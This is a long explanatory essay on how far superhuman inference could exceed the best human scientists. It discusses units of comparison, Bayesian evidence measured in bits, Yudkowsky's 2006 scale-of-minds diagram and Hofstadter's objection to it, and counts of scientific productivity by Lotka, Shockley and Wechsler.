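# How far superhuman inference could exceed the best human scientists

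## What is being compared, and in what units

Inference is the step from observations to a conclusion about what lies behind them. A doctor infers a disease from symptoms, and a physicist infers a law from measurements. Superhuman inference would be inference better than any person can do. People who write about artificial intelligence disagree about how far the best scientist stands above the average one, and how far above the best a machine could stand. One side holds that average people and Albert Einstein sit close together on a scale that runs far beyond both, and that a perfect reasoner could learn from a little data what human scientists needed a great deal of data to learn. The other side replies that the gap between ordinary and great scientists is already large, or that limits on data, experiments and computing power leave less room above the great ones than the first side supposes.

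A superintelligence here means a system far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term as an intellect that greatly outdoes humans in nearly every domain of interest, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

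"Human-level" is a much lower bar. The expert surveys that Bostrom reports define it as a machine that does most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The human range is the distance from a low or average human performer to the best one, Good's cleverest man, on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because Good's "far" and Bostrom's "greatly" have no units.

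### Four units of distance

IQ is a poor unit for this comparison because a score only reports where a person stands among other people. A score of 200 is not twice a score of 100 in any useful sense, and the scale has no place for a chimpanzee. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) invents an extended scale that puts a rat at 10, a chimp at 30, the "village idiot" at 60, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200, but warns that IQ does not work like that. The human range takes up most of this scale only because the numbers were chosen that way. *The range of human intelligence*, a web page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, concedes that no general measure of performance is meaningful across all possible minds. People instead use several partial measures, and four of them recur in this dispute, often without a label.

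One possible measure is output, meaning the discoveries, proofs or papers a mind produces, or the money they are worth. A second is how much evidence a mind needs to reach the right conclusion, where less is better. A third is the effort or computing power needed to build the system. Unlike the first two, it measures the difficulty of the builder's task, so it applies to people only indirectly, as the extra effort or computing power needed to build a machine that matches the best scientist instead of an average one. A fourth is similarity of brain design, meaning how many changes separate one brain from another.

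Good used two of these units within a page and got very different distances. He adopted an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he added that the sign was uncertain. He also thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellectual attainments, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. Neither figure rests on a calculation, and the first is at least half playful, but they don't contradict each other, because the first measures value to the world and the second measures building cost.

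In the most quoted version of the first side's case, the unit is similarity of design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose diagram of the scale of minds is the best-known picture in the dispute, wrote in *My Childhood Role Model* that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny "in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he places the chimpanzee much further away. Bostrom, however, writes that "relatively minor changes" in brain size and wiring brought an enormous gain in ability as humans evolved from the ancestor they share with the great apes. Nobody has an agreed way to measure differences in design, so we can't tell whether the one between chimpanzees and humans is better described as large or minor. If Bostrom is right, a small difference in design can produce an enormous difference in output, and the similarity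 of Einstein's brain to other brains doesn't limit how much more he could do with it.

AI Impacts makes the same point with runners, whose bodies follow nearly the same plan although the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Similar designs can also take very different amounts of effort to build. A brain-dead person often has much the same cognitive architecture as a living one, yet an engineer who could build the equivalent of the first would not be close to building the equivalent of the second. And if some of the variation between people comes from harmful mutations, it resembles the difference between a working machine and one with a random part broken, which is little help in estimating how hard it would be to improve the working machine. This is one way to ease a conflict that the blog Slate Star Codex described in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising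 Mouse* (2017), which is that human brains are nearly alike, yet computers took decades to get from mediocre human level to genius level in field after field.

The gap between two scientists can be much larger when measured by output than by the evidence they need. Suppose two chemists, Adler and Brandt, work on the same series of problems, and in each problem exactly one of 1,024 compounds is the catalyst they want. Each runs one experiment a day. Adler needs 17 experiments to identify the catalyst with confidence and Brandt needs 34, so they differ by a factor of 2 in evidence needed. But the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, so over the years Adler collects 50 discoveries and Brandt collects one, made while Adler was in hospital. The factor of 50 in output depends on that rule for giving credit, since without Adler, Brandt would have found each of those 50 catalysts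 17 days later. The gap in output can also be the smaller one. If experiments took almost no time and every result took a year to write up, even a fiftyfold advantage in evidence would leave the two with almost the same output.

Machines complicate the comparison because they can raise output without reasoning any better. Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence of speed, collective size and quality, and *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, considers what multiplying each by ten would do. A person running at ten times the speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner. It is not obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean. A thousand copies of Brandt, each with a laboratory and a problem of its own, would produce far more than Adler, but each would still need 34 experiments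 per catalyst.

No single figure describes the human range, even on scales with a true zero, where ratios make sense. AI Impacts thinks it likely that the best humans are many times better than mediocre ones at many tasks. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* finds that for abilities measurable on an absolute scale, including running, the spread across nearly the whole population is surprisingly often only two- or threefold. Both can be right, because they cover different abilities and measure the range differently.

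### Weighing hypotheses

Of the four units, evidence has the most exact mathematics. A hypothesis is a candidate explanation, such as "compound 700 is the catalyst". Its prior is the probability that a reasoner gives it before seeing the data. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, joins the three:

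odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H₁ and H₂ for the two hypotheses and e for the evidence,

P(H₁ | e) / P(H₂ | e) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂)]

where P(H₁ | e) is the probability of H₁ given that e has turned up, and P(e | H₁) is the probability of e if H₁ is true.

*Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a traveller at an airport who expects a lift from either Andrew or Betty and thinks them equally likely, so the odds start at 1:1. The car is blue, and Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue car. It honks, which Betty is four times as likely to do. It was also there before the traveller, which is twice as likely with Betty. If the three clues are independent, the odds on Betty are ½ × 4 × 2, or 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent.

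Because ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so it is convenient to measure evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. In the airport example, the total is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 bits, or odds of 4:1 in Betty's favour.

Suppose Adler's 1,024 compounds all start out equally likely. If each experiment could rule out exactly half of the remaining compounds without error, ten experiments would narrow 1,024 to one, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. This is why picking one possibility out of 1,024 is said to take 10 bits. Real experiments are seldom so clean, and 10 bits of fallible evidence would leave the answer uncertain. Each bit doubles the odds on the right compound against all the others together, so 10 bits would raise them from 1:1,023 to 1,024:1,023, a probability just over 50%.

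Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* illustrates the same mistake with a lottery that has 131,115,985 possible tickets. A test that always passes the winning ticket and passes only one losing ticket in 131 million will leave, on average, two tickets, the winner and one loser. To be 99 per cent sure of the catalyst, a chemist needs about 17 bits, since 17 doublings take the odds from 1:1,023 to roughly 128:1. Adler's 17 experiments therefore provide one bit each, while Brandt, who reads the results less well, gets half a bit from each experiment.

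In a comment on the lottery essay, a reader fairly objects that it treats the bits that answer a question and the bits that shift odds as the same quantity. The ten clean experiments show how they differ. Most halvings of the list nearly double the odds (from 1:1,023 to 1:511, then 1:255), but the tenth takes them from even to certainty, which no finite number of doublings can do.

Counting bits also shows why the number of observations is a bad measure of the amount of evidence. Mark Xu points out that telling a stranger his name moves the stranger's odds that he is called Mark Xu from perhaps one in a million to about 20:1 in favour. That is a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or roughly 24 bits. Adler collects fewer bits than that in two and a half weeks in the laboratory. To assess a claim that a superior mind could learn a great deal from little data, we need to check how many bits those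 data carry about the question, which can be far more or far fewer than the amount of data suggests.

No reasoner can extract more information from evidence than it contains. A summary printed with W. Ross Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) states that even the so-called genius cannot escape the laws of information. The limit also applies to an ideal reasoner, an imagined mind that updates by Bayes' rule over all its hypotheses without error and with unlimited computing power. Each task therefore has a ceiling, the best performance any reasoner could reach with the information available. Lack of computing power alone may keep actual minds below that ceiling, since the full Bayesian calculation is infeasible for most real problems. Good noted that a rational procedure must allow for the expected cost of handling information, "including theorizing".

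### Finding the hypothesis

Adler had a list of possibilities, and so does anyone who buys a lottery ticket, since the rules fix every combination in advance. A scientist facing a new phenomenon often has no list and must think of candidate explanations before weighing them. Bayes' rule gives no method for this step, which is called hypothesis generation.

The omission matters because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Yudkowsky observes that if a reasoner gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly 0, no amount of evidence can raise it. A hypothesis that nobody has thought of is in much the same position, because no one counts the data in its favour. Suppose the real catalyst is a mixture of two compounds and is not among the 1,024. Adler can then interpret every experiment perfectly and still become very confident in whichever of the 1,024 best fits the data.

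Generating a hypothesis also takes evidence. *Amount of Evidence*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, notes that the more complicated or improbable a hypothesis is, the more evidence a reasoner needs just to single it out from its many competitors. Formal ideals such as Solomonoff induction avoid this difficulty by starting with every computable hypothesis, which is a large part of what makes them ideal.

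How much better a machine could be at this stage depends on what the stage involves. Good credited people with the edge in imagination and machines with the edge in speed and accuracy, but added that much of the imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, and that many ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. If scientific imagination can be reduced in the same way, it is a search through a very large space, and more computing power would produce more of it without any new data. If not, speed will help less. Either way, a person could be close to the best possible performance at weighing hypotheses and far below it at finding them, and a single figure for "inference" would not show that difference.

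### Two claims

The dispute is usually presented as a line with Einstein somewhere on it, a picture that combines two claims. The narrow-range claim says that the human range is small compared with the whole scale of possible minds. The large-room claim says that possible minds reach far above the best human. Yudkowsky holds both, and he would put a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, at the right-hand end of his scale. Neither claim implies the other, so an argument for one does not establish the other. We can see this by considering a task scored from 0 to a ceiling of 100.

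| How people score | Low performer | Best human | Narrow range? | Large room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunched near the top | 93 | 97 | Yes | No |
| Bunched near the bottom | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Spread over nearly everything | 10 | 95 | No | No |
| Spread widely, with space above | 10 | 45 | No | Yes |

Adler and Brandt's results are consistent with more than one of these worlds. If an experiment can at most double the odds, Adler's 17 experiments are already the minimum, and no machine could identify the catalyst with fewer of the same kind. If each result carries five bits, most of them in details that neither chemist knows how to read, an ideal reasoner would need only four experiments. The human range is a factor of 2 in both cases, so comparing the chemists with each other can't show which case is true, and somebody has to study the experiments themselves to find out.

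The two claims are not fully independent, because if the space above people is vast enough, any human range is small beside it and the narrow-range claim follows. A claim that the range is small therefore needs to specify what it is small compared with. AI Impacts argues that the human range is large relative to the space below it, and explicitly leaves open how far the space above extends. A reader could accept that conclusion and still agree with Yudkowsky that the best human stands very low on the whole scale.

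## The 2006 diagram and Hofstadter's objection

In May 2006, Stanford University hosted the first Singularity Summit, a day of talks on the idea that machines will become more intelligent than people and then change the world faster than anyone can foresee. Yudkowsky spoke there, and so did Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist Yudkowsky admired. Hofstadter had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. He looked at Yudkowsky's diagram of the scale of minds and told him that Einstein was in the wrong place on it.

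Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* shows three horizontal scales of intelligence. The first shows intelligence as people meet it in everyday life, with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. The second places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the two men side by side, and continues to the right. The third is based on a remark by the AI researcher Carl Shulman about how some academics seem to picture intelligence. It places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" and Einstein at equal distances, jokingly ranking the transhuman, a person improved beyond the human norm, below Einstein.

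### Three reasons for the second line

Yudkowsky gives three reasons for preferring the second line. Two of them support the narrow-range claim, and the last supports the large-room claim.

Yudkowsky begins with the shared anatomy, and dismisses whatever genetic differences Einstein had as "engine tweaks". A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay appeared in 2008, thought he had undersold the point, because a mouse's brain has the same parts too. But if a list of shared parts puts Einstein next to the village idiot, it also puts the mouse next to them, so it can't explain why the diagram places animals further away. To explain that, Yudkowsky needs the missing measure of differences in design.

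Yudkowsky's next reason is that the village idiot differs far more in design from a chimpanzee than from Einstein. The evolutionary timeline somewhat supports this. Another commenter puts the last common ancestor of people and chimpanzees at 6 to 7 million years ago, and ancestors with basically our anatomy at 500,000 years ago, so evolution had more than ten times as long to produce the first difference as it has had to work on people since. Yudkowsky also says that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants may not see much of a difference either. But a chimpanzee is a poor judge because it knows no physics, just as someone who can't read music can't tell a good score from a bad one, however much the scores differ. It also isn't obvious that a much better mind would find the two men alike, since people who study chimpanzees can easily tell a clever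 one from a dull one.

The last reason is that evolution did not shape human brains for science. Our ancestors needed to chase deer, throw spears and argue for a larger share of the meat, and Einstein did physics with a brain built for that life. Yudkowsky compares this to building the fastest car ever made entirely of Jello. He cites the known biases in human judgement as signs of the poor fit, along with the effort it takes a brain with trillions of synapses to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He also calculates that if having an important insight takes no more than five minutes, a person awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. That figure leaves out the work that leads to an insight, so it is weak evidence of how many insights any mind could have. The multiplication example is better evidence. A commenter objects that some people do such sums easily,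 but a cheap calculator beats them all, so it is plainly possible to exceed people enormously in arithmetic. The example does not settle whether the same is true in physics.

The third reason also complicates the other two. A later commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that people have almost no innate capacity for theoretical physics, so a small change in the brain, combined with years of training, can produce a huge difference relative to typical ability, which is close to zero. If so, the worse human brains suit physics, the further ahead of other people Einstein can be in what he achieves. Yudkowsky's best argument for a lot of room above the best human scientists is therefore also a reason to expect a wide range in human output.

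### The evidence for the exchange

Yudkowsky recalled in 2008 that Hofstadter replied, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, because he had known about the Jupiter Brain since he was twelve and thought that kind of thing belonged on the right.

Other sources confirm the setting. Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), a blogger's summary of a video of Yudkowsky's talk, reports that he argued the range of human intelligence is quite small. The blogger describes a scale from "the lowest lifeforms to humans", so at least one viewer was struck by the space below people rather than the space above them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, helped to found the conference. MIRI's archive page, *Singularity Summit*, lists audio of his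 talk, Hofstadter's talk and two panel sessions, and Boing Boing (2007) reported that full video and audio were online. The remark may be on one of those recordings if it was made on stage, but Yudkowsky doesn't say whether Hofstadter made it there or in private.

Two audience members wrote accounts of the day, and neither mentions the exchange. One, in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, found Hofstadter's talk as interesting as that of the lead speaker, the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The other, on Daily Kos, doesn't mention Hofstadter at all. Everything said about Hofstadter's objection therefore rests on one sentence that Yudkowsky remembered, and Yudkowsky records no reasons for the objection. The omissions don't give a reason to doubt him, since he was reporting an objection to his own view.

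### What "way off on the right" could mean

Judging by his words, Hofstadter probably had a different unit in mind. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon separates a scale of design effort from a scale of output. She says the distance from chimpanzee to human is obviously far larger than the distance between two humans in design effort, but less obviously so in output, especially if we compare plain amounts and not their logarithms. Another commenter sides with Hofstadter outright, arguing that Einstein seems able to solve many times more problems than the village idiot and to understand many times more things well. This commenter thinks a scale of intelligence should show differences in performance, regardless of anatomy.

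Salamon's remark about logarithms matters because the choice of scale can change which picture the same figures support. Suppose that a chimpanzee can solve one problem in some large collection, the village idiot 1,000 and Einstein 10,000. On a linear scale, 90 per cent of the distance from the chimpanzee to Einstein lies between the village idiot and Einstein, which is Hofstadter's picture. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number of problems by ten, the village idiot is three steps above the chimpanzee and Einstein is only one step further on, which is close to Yudkowsky's picture.

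If we add a mind that can solve a trillion problems, the chimpanzee and both men are so close to the left end of the ordinary line that nobody could draw them apart. On the logarithmic line, Einstein is four steps out of twelve, or a third of the way along. So the kind of line that puts the two men close together also shrinks the room above them, and anyone who draws both features in one diagram should say which kind of line it is. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's line was closer to logarithmic and the academics' line closer to ordinary, but that neither was clearly one or the other.

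Yudkowsky replied to Salamon in the same discussion that she had a fair point, but he doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as the commenters supposed. He said anyone can produce a huge gap by choosing a measure such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He wanted to measure whatever in a mind produces accomplishments. He imagined two clones of Einstein with the same education, one locked in an asylum and the other free to do physics. The clones would be equally intelligent despite their very different records. This is a good argument against measuring intelligence by fame, but it doesn't answer the commenter who measured what Einstein was able to understand, since the clone in the asylum would understand just as much as the free one.

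He also imagined a virus that kills so many people with high IQs that the whole distribution moves down by one standard deviation, or 15 points. The next generation would still have physicists, he says, because children who would once have grown up to manage a McDonald's would now be the bright ones, and universities would train them. He is surely right about who would get the jobs. But if IQ follows a normal curve, people with an IQ of 160 or more on the old scale would become about 110 times rarer, falling from roughly 250,000 to 2,300 in a population of eight billion. If some discoveries need such people, far fewer of those discoveries would be made, even with every physics professorship filled. How much science would lose depends on how much more the best scientists produce than average ones, which is an empirical question.

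Another comment points out that Einstein and the village idiot both learned a language without lessons, could guess what other people wanted, and knew how solid objects behave. It suggests that they may differ much more in slow, deliberate reasoning, which depends on methods that a culture has taken centuries to develop. The commenter says that good reasoners do more of this in 30 minutes than an average person does in a lifetime, but also that they do as much in a day as the village idiot does in six months. Together, these figures would make the village idiot a far better reasoner than the average person. The distinction between shared abilities and deliberate reasoning is still useful, because it allows the human range to be narrow for one set of abilities and wide for another.

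A second reading is that Hofstadter objected only to how the diagram was drawn. Its line changes from solid to dotted towards the right, which is a common way to mark where data end and projections begin. One commenter wondered whether Hofstadter simply thought that the highest mind known to exist should stand at that point. If so, he and Yudkowsky didn't disagree about minds. But this reading doesn't address how close Einstein is to the village idiot, who was next to him in the diagram that Yudkowsky says Hofstadter was looking at. Moving the end of the solid line would leave the two as close together as before.

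The remaining possibility is that Hofstadter doubted there would be anything to put further right on the diagram. He would then have been denying the large-room claim, or at least refusing to take it for granted. His statements elsewhere give this reading some support.

### Hofstadter's doubts, and his change of mind

Hofstadter's talk at the Summit was called *Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario*. *Science and Reason* counted him among the less hostile sceptics and described the need for much more rigorous discussion of the subject as his best point. Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blog post about a video of Hofstadter at a Stanford summit, reports that he doubted the short timescales and the promises of immortality. He also worried that mainstream scientists were neither taking the core ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them.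 The blogger was unsure of the year, but MIRI lists Hofstadter as a speaker only in 2006.

Hofstadter's feelings about AI were stronger than his arguments. In an interview that circulated in 2008, quoted at length in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, he said he would have been extremely upset if AI had come close to human intelligence in 30 years. It would have made him fear that "our minds and souls were not deep". He supposed that AI would arrive eventually but did not want to be around when it did. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes him from the same interview as saying that Kurzweil's ideas, if they came to pass, "certainly would spell the end of human life". He thought minds above ours were remote, but he wasn't claiming they were impossible. He valued the depth of human minds in a way that makes "far to the right" a natural place for Einstein.

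By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind about how far off such machines were. In *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of Amy Jo Kim's podcast Getting2Alpha, he said that when he started out around 1960, a single typing error could ruin a program, and he expected it to take hundreds of years before anything approached the human mind. He pictured machines gradually approaching the human level "from beneath" and believed they could rival people in principle, but never imagined they would overtake them. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, translated between languages and wrote poetry. Part of him now expected machines to eclipse people within five years, part of him expected it within twenty, and another part had no idea.

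This recollection is the best evidence for the third reading. If in 2006 Hofstadter pictured machines slowly approaching the human level from below, the greatest human minds would have been the top of any scale he had reason to draw. The first reading may also be true. He told Kim that his interest in minds began partly with admiration for certain creative geniuses, and that he left graduate school in mathematics because he found it too abstract. Someone with that history could well think the distance from an ordinary mind to Einstein's was enormous, whatever he thought about machines.

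Hofstadter didn't mention Einstein or Yudkowsky's diagram to Kim, and nothing he said retracts his 2006 remark. He did accept the large-room claim, since he thought it conceivable that something far more intelligent than people would become as incomprehensible to us "as we are to cockroaches". On a scale that included such a mind, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein would fall within a small part of the line. In that limited sense, his later view implies the narrow-range claim, but he could consistently add that Einstein understood many times more than ordinary people do.

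His reasons in 2023 were also different from Yudkowsky's. He said that ChatGPT might do in a second what took him an hour, a factor of 3,600, and that such systems had perhaps a million or a billion times more knowledge than he had. Those are advantages in speed and memory, and they don't show that a system can draw a better conclusion from the same observations. At the time, he still thought the systems made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. He had seen ChatGPT offer a proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1, because 3 × 1 + 1 is 4. He was also shaken because these networks pass signals in one direction only, and he had never expected deep thinking to come from such a simple arrangement. It made him suspect that the human mind was less complex than he had believed when he wrote his books. A simple mechanism can still produce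 very unequal results, so a simpler human mind would not necessarily mean a smaller gap between Einstein and everyone else.

### Higher minds without the fiction

Yudkowsky had no such systems to point to in 2008, so he used fictional examples for the right of his line. They included Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's comic novels that deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax before its data banks are connected, and the Elders of Arisia from E. E. Smith's space operas. He conceded that this was "the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence", but argued that science fiction at least frees readers from assuming that the world will always contain people much like themselves and nobody better. One commenter replied that when an AI researcher disagrees with you and you tell him to read more science fiction, it isn't clear which of you is wrong.

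Even without the novels, Yudkowsky still has the argument that evolution built the human brain for work other than science. This is a reason to expect that a mind designed for science would do better, but we can't use it to estimate how much better. A commenter on Overcoming Bias adds a second argument from evolution. If our ancestors had been clever enough to develop technology much earlier, they would have done so, and would have reached our present stage then. We should therefore expect human intelligence to be only a little above the minimum that technology requires. This is a strong reason to think that people are near the bottom of the range of minds that could do science, but the argument would hold even if the top of that range were quite close.

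That depends partly on how ability grows with computing power, which the commenters disagreed about. One cited a method for finding the shortest route by which a salesman can visit a number of cities. Each extra city roughly doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities, because 2 to the 20th power is about a million. If scientific thinking were like this, even a planet-sized brain would gain disappointingly little from its size. The same commenter conceded that such rapid growth in work would rule out superintelligent AI as surely as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. But another pointed out that intelligent beings already exist, which is evidence that intelligence does not require exact solutions to problems of this kind. Human salesmen find decent routes without finding the best one. The salesman example doesn't show how quickly more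 computing power improves a decent answer.

Another sceptic made a similar point about carbon. Predicting exactly what 12 grams of it will do requires data on every atom. Even at one bit per atom, a connection carrying a billion bits a second would take about 19 million years to deliver that data. Any real mind must therefore take shortcuts and guess which variables matter. This objection is sound against a machine that knows everything but weaker against one that knows much more than Einstein, because Einstein had to take shortcuts too, and the argument doesn't show that his were anywhere near the best available.

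### Is there a single line at all?

Both sides so far have assumed that minds can be ranked along a line. Several commenters on the essay rejected this assumption, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised the same objection in 2026. One commenter on Overcoming Bias would replace the line with a branching tree, since evolution has sometimes found very different ways to do the same thing. Another mentioned a baboon that worked as a railway signalman in the late nineteenth century, a job the commenter would not trust the village idiot to do.

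The objection most undermines the placement of Einstein. If visual recognition gets most of the weight, a chimpanzee, a typical person and Einstein are very close together. If language does, the two people are side by side and the chimpanzee is well behind. If theoretical physics does, Einstein is far ahead and the typical person is down among the chimpanzees and mice, because none of them do any. The commenter who set out these cases thought there were good arguments for each weighting. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could therefore agree about every creature's abilities and still draw the diagram differently.

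Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, replies to the general form of the objection in *We're Not Platonists*. He argues that talk of greater and lesser intelligence requires only a word for abilities that tend to go together, not a single pure essence. Strength is similar. A climber may have a stronger grip than a weightlifter but a much weaker back, yet everyone can agree that a gorilla is stronger than a child. Mental abilities in people do tend to go together, and psychologists summarise the correlation with a single statistical factor, *g*. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly argued that any exact figure for intelligence is an arbitrary weighted average, but that the correlation is real enough to support rough comparisons, such as that people are more intelligent than chimpanzees and chimpanzees more intelligent than mice.

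This reply works well for animals and people but less well for machines, whose abilities need not be correlated the way human abilities are. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and be unable to hold a conversation, so its place on a general line would depend entirely on how much weight each ability is given. The large-room claim avoids this problem because it can be stated without a line. Its defenders can claim, for each task that science requires, that a machine could go far beyond the best person. The definition of superintelligence, with its "practically all cognitive tasks", already has this form. Such a claim is harder to prove than one about a line, because there are many tasks to check and the best people may already be close to the ceiling on some of them. The narrow-range claim can also be divided by task, but then it has no single answer, because the range is narrow for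 some tasks and wide for others.

### What separates people from chimpanzees

The chimpanzee on the diagram also matters to the wider argument. Bostrom says that minor changes in the brain once brought an enormous gain in ability. If so, another such change might put a machine as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. In *Reflections on Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding disputes Bostrom's premise. He thinks most of the human advantage comes from culture, the tools and knowledge built up over many generations, and comparatively little from individual brainpower.

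The point has force, because a person raised alone in a forest would invent neither writing nor metalworking, and might do no better there than a chimpanzee. But a chimpanzee raised in a city doesn't learn to read, so brains must account for part of the difference. A commenter on Overcoming Bias makes this case by asking how an adult chimpanzee's mind would do in kindergarten if it were put into a five-year-old's body. The comment about the minimum for technology suggests that once brains were good enough for knowledge to pass between people and down the generations, ability grew much faster than brains did.

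If that is right, the gap between chimpanzees and people is a poor guide to the next step, because it came from crossing a threshold that people have already crossed. Unless there is another threshold further up, and nobody has identified one, a machine somewhat better than people would be more like a cleverer person than like a person among chimpanzees. Culture would not hold a machine back for long, though, because the machine could start with everything people have written down, and a thousand copies of it could share what each learned. Vinding's argument also leaves open how much better than people a machine could be at using the same knowledge.

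The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain, and that no mind could surpass ours except in speed and memory. The village idiot and Einstein are both universal explainers and chimpanzees are not, so Deutsch's view puts the two men together, as Yudkowsky does, but leaves nothing of a higher kind to their right. He would presumably reject the comparison with cockroaches, because a cockroach can't understand any explanation, while we could follow any that a machine gave us if we had enough time and paper.

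Even if Deutsch is right about what minds can reach in principle, differences in speed and memory can be as large as any that Yudkowsky imagined. An explanation that would take a person 10,000 years to work through is out of reach in practice. Universality also doesn't limit how much evidence a mind needs. The chemists Adler and Brandt are both universal explainers, yet Brandt needs twice as many experiments as Adler to find a catalyst. A machine that needed only four experiments wouldn't understand anything that they couldn't in principle, but it would have the answer by the end of the first week.

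## How much more the best scientists produce than average ones

Hofstadter thought Einstein belonged far above the village idiot on a scale of intelligence. Publication records give him some support, because a few scientists publish dozens of times as much as others in the same building. On simple tasks such as sorting cards, though, the best performers in a thousand are only two or three times as good as the worst. Both findings can be true because small differences in basic ability can produce large differences in scientific output.

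### Counting papers

Alfred Lotka, a statistician and mathematical biologist, made the best-known early count of how much individual scientists publish. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), he counted publications by nearly 7,000 chemists, whose surnames began with A or B in an index of chemical literature for 1907 to 1916, and about 1,300 physicists from a history of physics. In both groups, the number of people with *n* publications was roughly proportional to 1/*n*², a pattern that became known as Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If the law holds exactly, about 61 per cent of authors publish only one paper and 6 per cent publish ten or more.

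Lotka's law makes it hard to give a single figure for how far the best scientist exceeds the average, because the ratio depends on how many scientists are compared. If the most prolific author in a field has 100 papers, the average is about three, so that author has some 30 times as many. If the longest record is 1,000 papers, the average rises only to about 4.5, and the top author has about 220 times as many. A larger group tends to include a longer record, which raises the ratio.

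Lotka's lists also leave out everyone who published nothing. The physicist William Shockley studied the staff of whole laboratories instead. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that, judging by publications, some people create new science at least fifty times as fast as others. He pointed out that people differ far less in how fast they can run a mile or speak. Clarence Zener returned to these data in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968). In a typical large laboratory, more than a third of the professional staff had published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction had written a major part of the papers.

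AI Impacts cites Shockley for a smaller figure, a factor of at least ten between the top researchers and the least productive. Neither figure can compare the top with staff who published nothing, because that would mean dividing by zero. Among those who did publish, Shockley found that the logarithm of the publication rate roughly follows a bell curve, which means the rate itself is roughly log-normal. If the factor of fifty separates the two ends of such a curve, the top is only about seven times the middle, since seven times seven is close to fifty. Seven is the more relevant number for comparing the best scientists with average ones, at least within one laboratory.

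Later counts have confirmed that the distribution is lopsided but have not settled which formula describes it. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis counted the articles that about 490,000 researchers had published in leading journals across 54 fields. A power law, the type of curve Lotka's law describes, fitted the counts far better than a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis did not test the power law against Shockley's log-normal curve, which also has a long tail. The choice between those two curves matters most for people as rare as Einstein, because very long publication records are much more common under a power law.

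### Wechsler's small ratios

In *The Range of Human Capacities*, Wechsler (1935) collected some ninety sets of measurements, on groups ranging from about 200 people to nearly 100,000, to see how much the most and least able people differ. He found that the range was much smaller than it seems when we compare Einstein's mathematical ability, or Shakespeare's gift for poetry, with that of average people, which makes the range look almost limitless.

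For each capacity, Wechsler divided the second-highest value in every thousand people by the second-lowest, leaving out the single most extreme person at each end. The psychologist William Stephenson (1936), in *The Range of Human Capacities*, a review that shares the book's title, lists some of the results:

| Capacity | Ratio between the extremes |
|---|---|
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
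| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

The ratio for IQ means very little, but the others are harder to dismiss and tend to increase with the complexity of the task. Stephenson accepted the method but thought Wechsler would have found much larger ratios if he had looked at more mental tests. In an intelligence test that about 400 students took each year at University College London, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. Stephenson added that a longer test would widen the gap, because slow students would still finish hardly any questions while quick ones kept scoring. He concluded that the ratio depends entirely on the choice of units.

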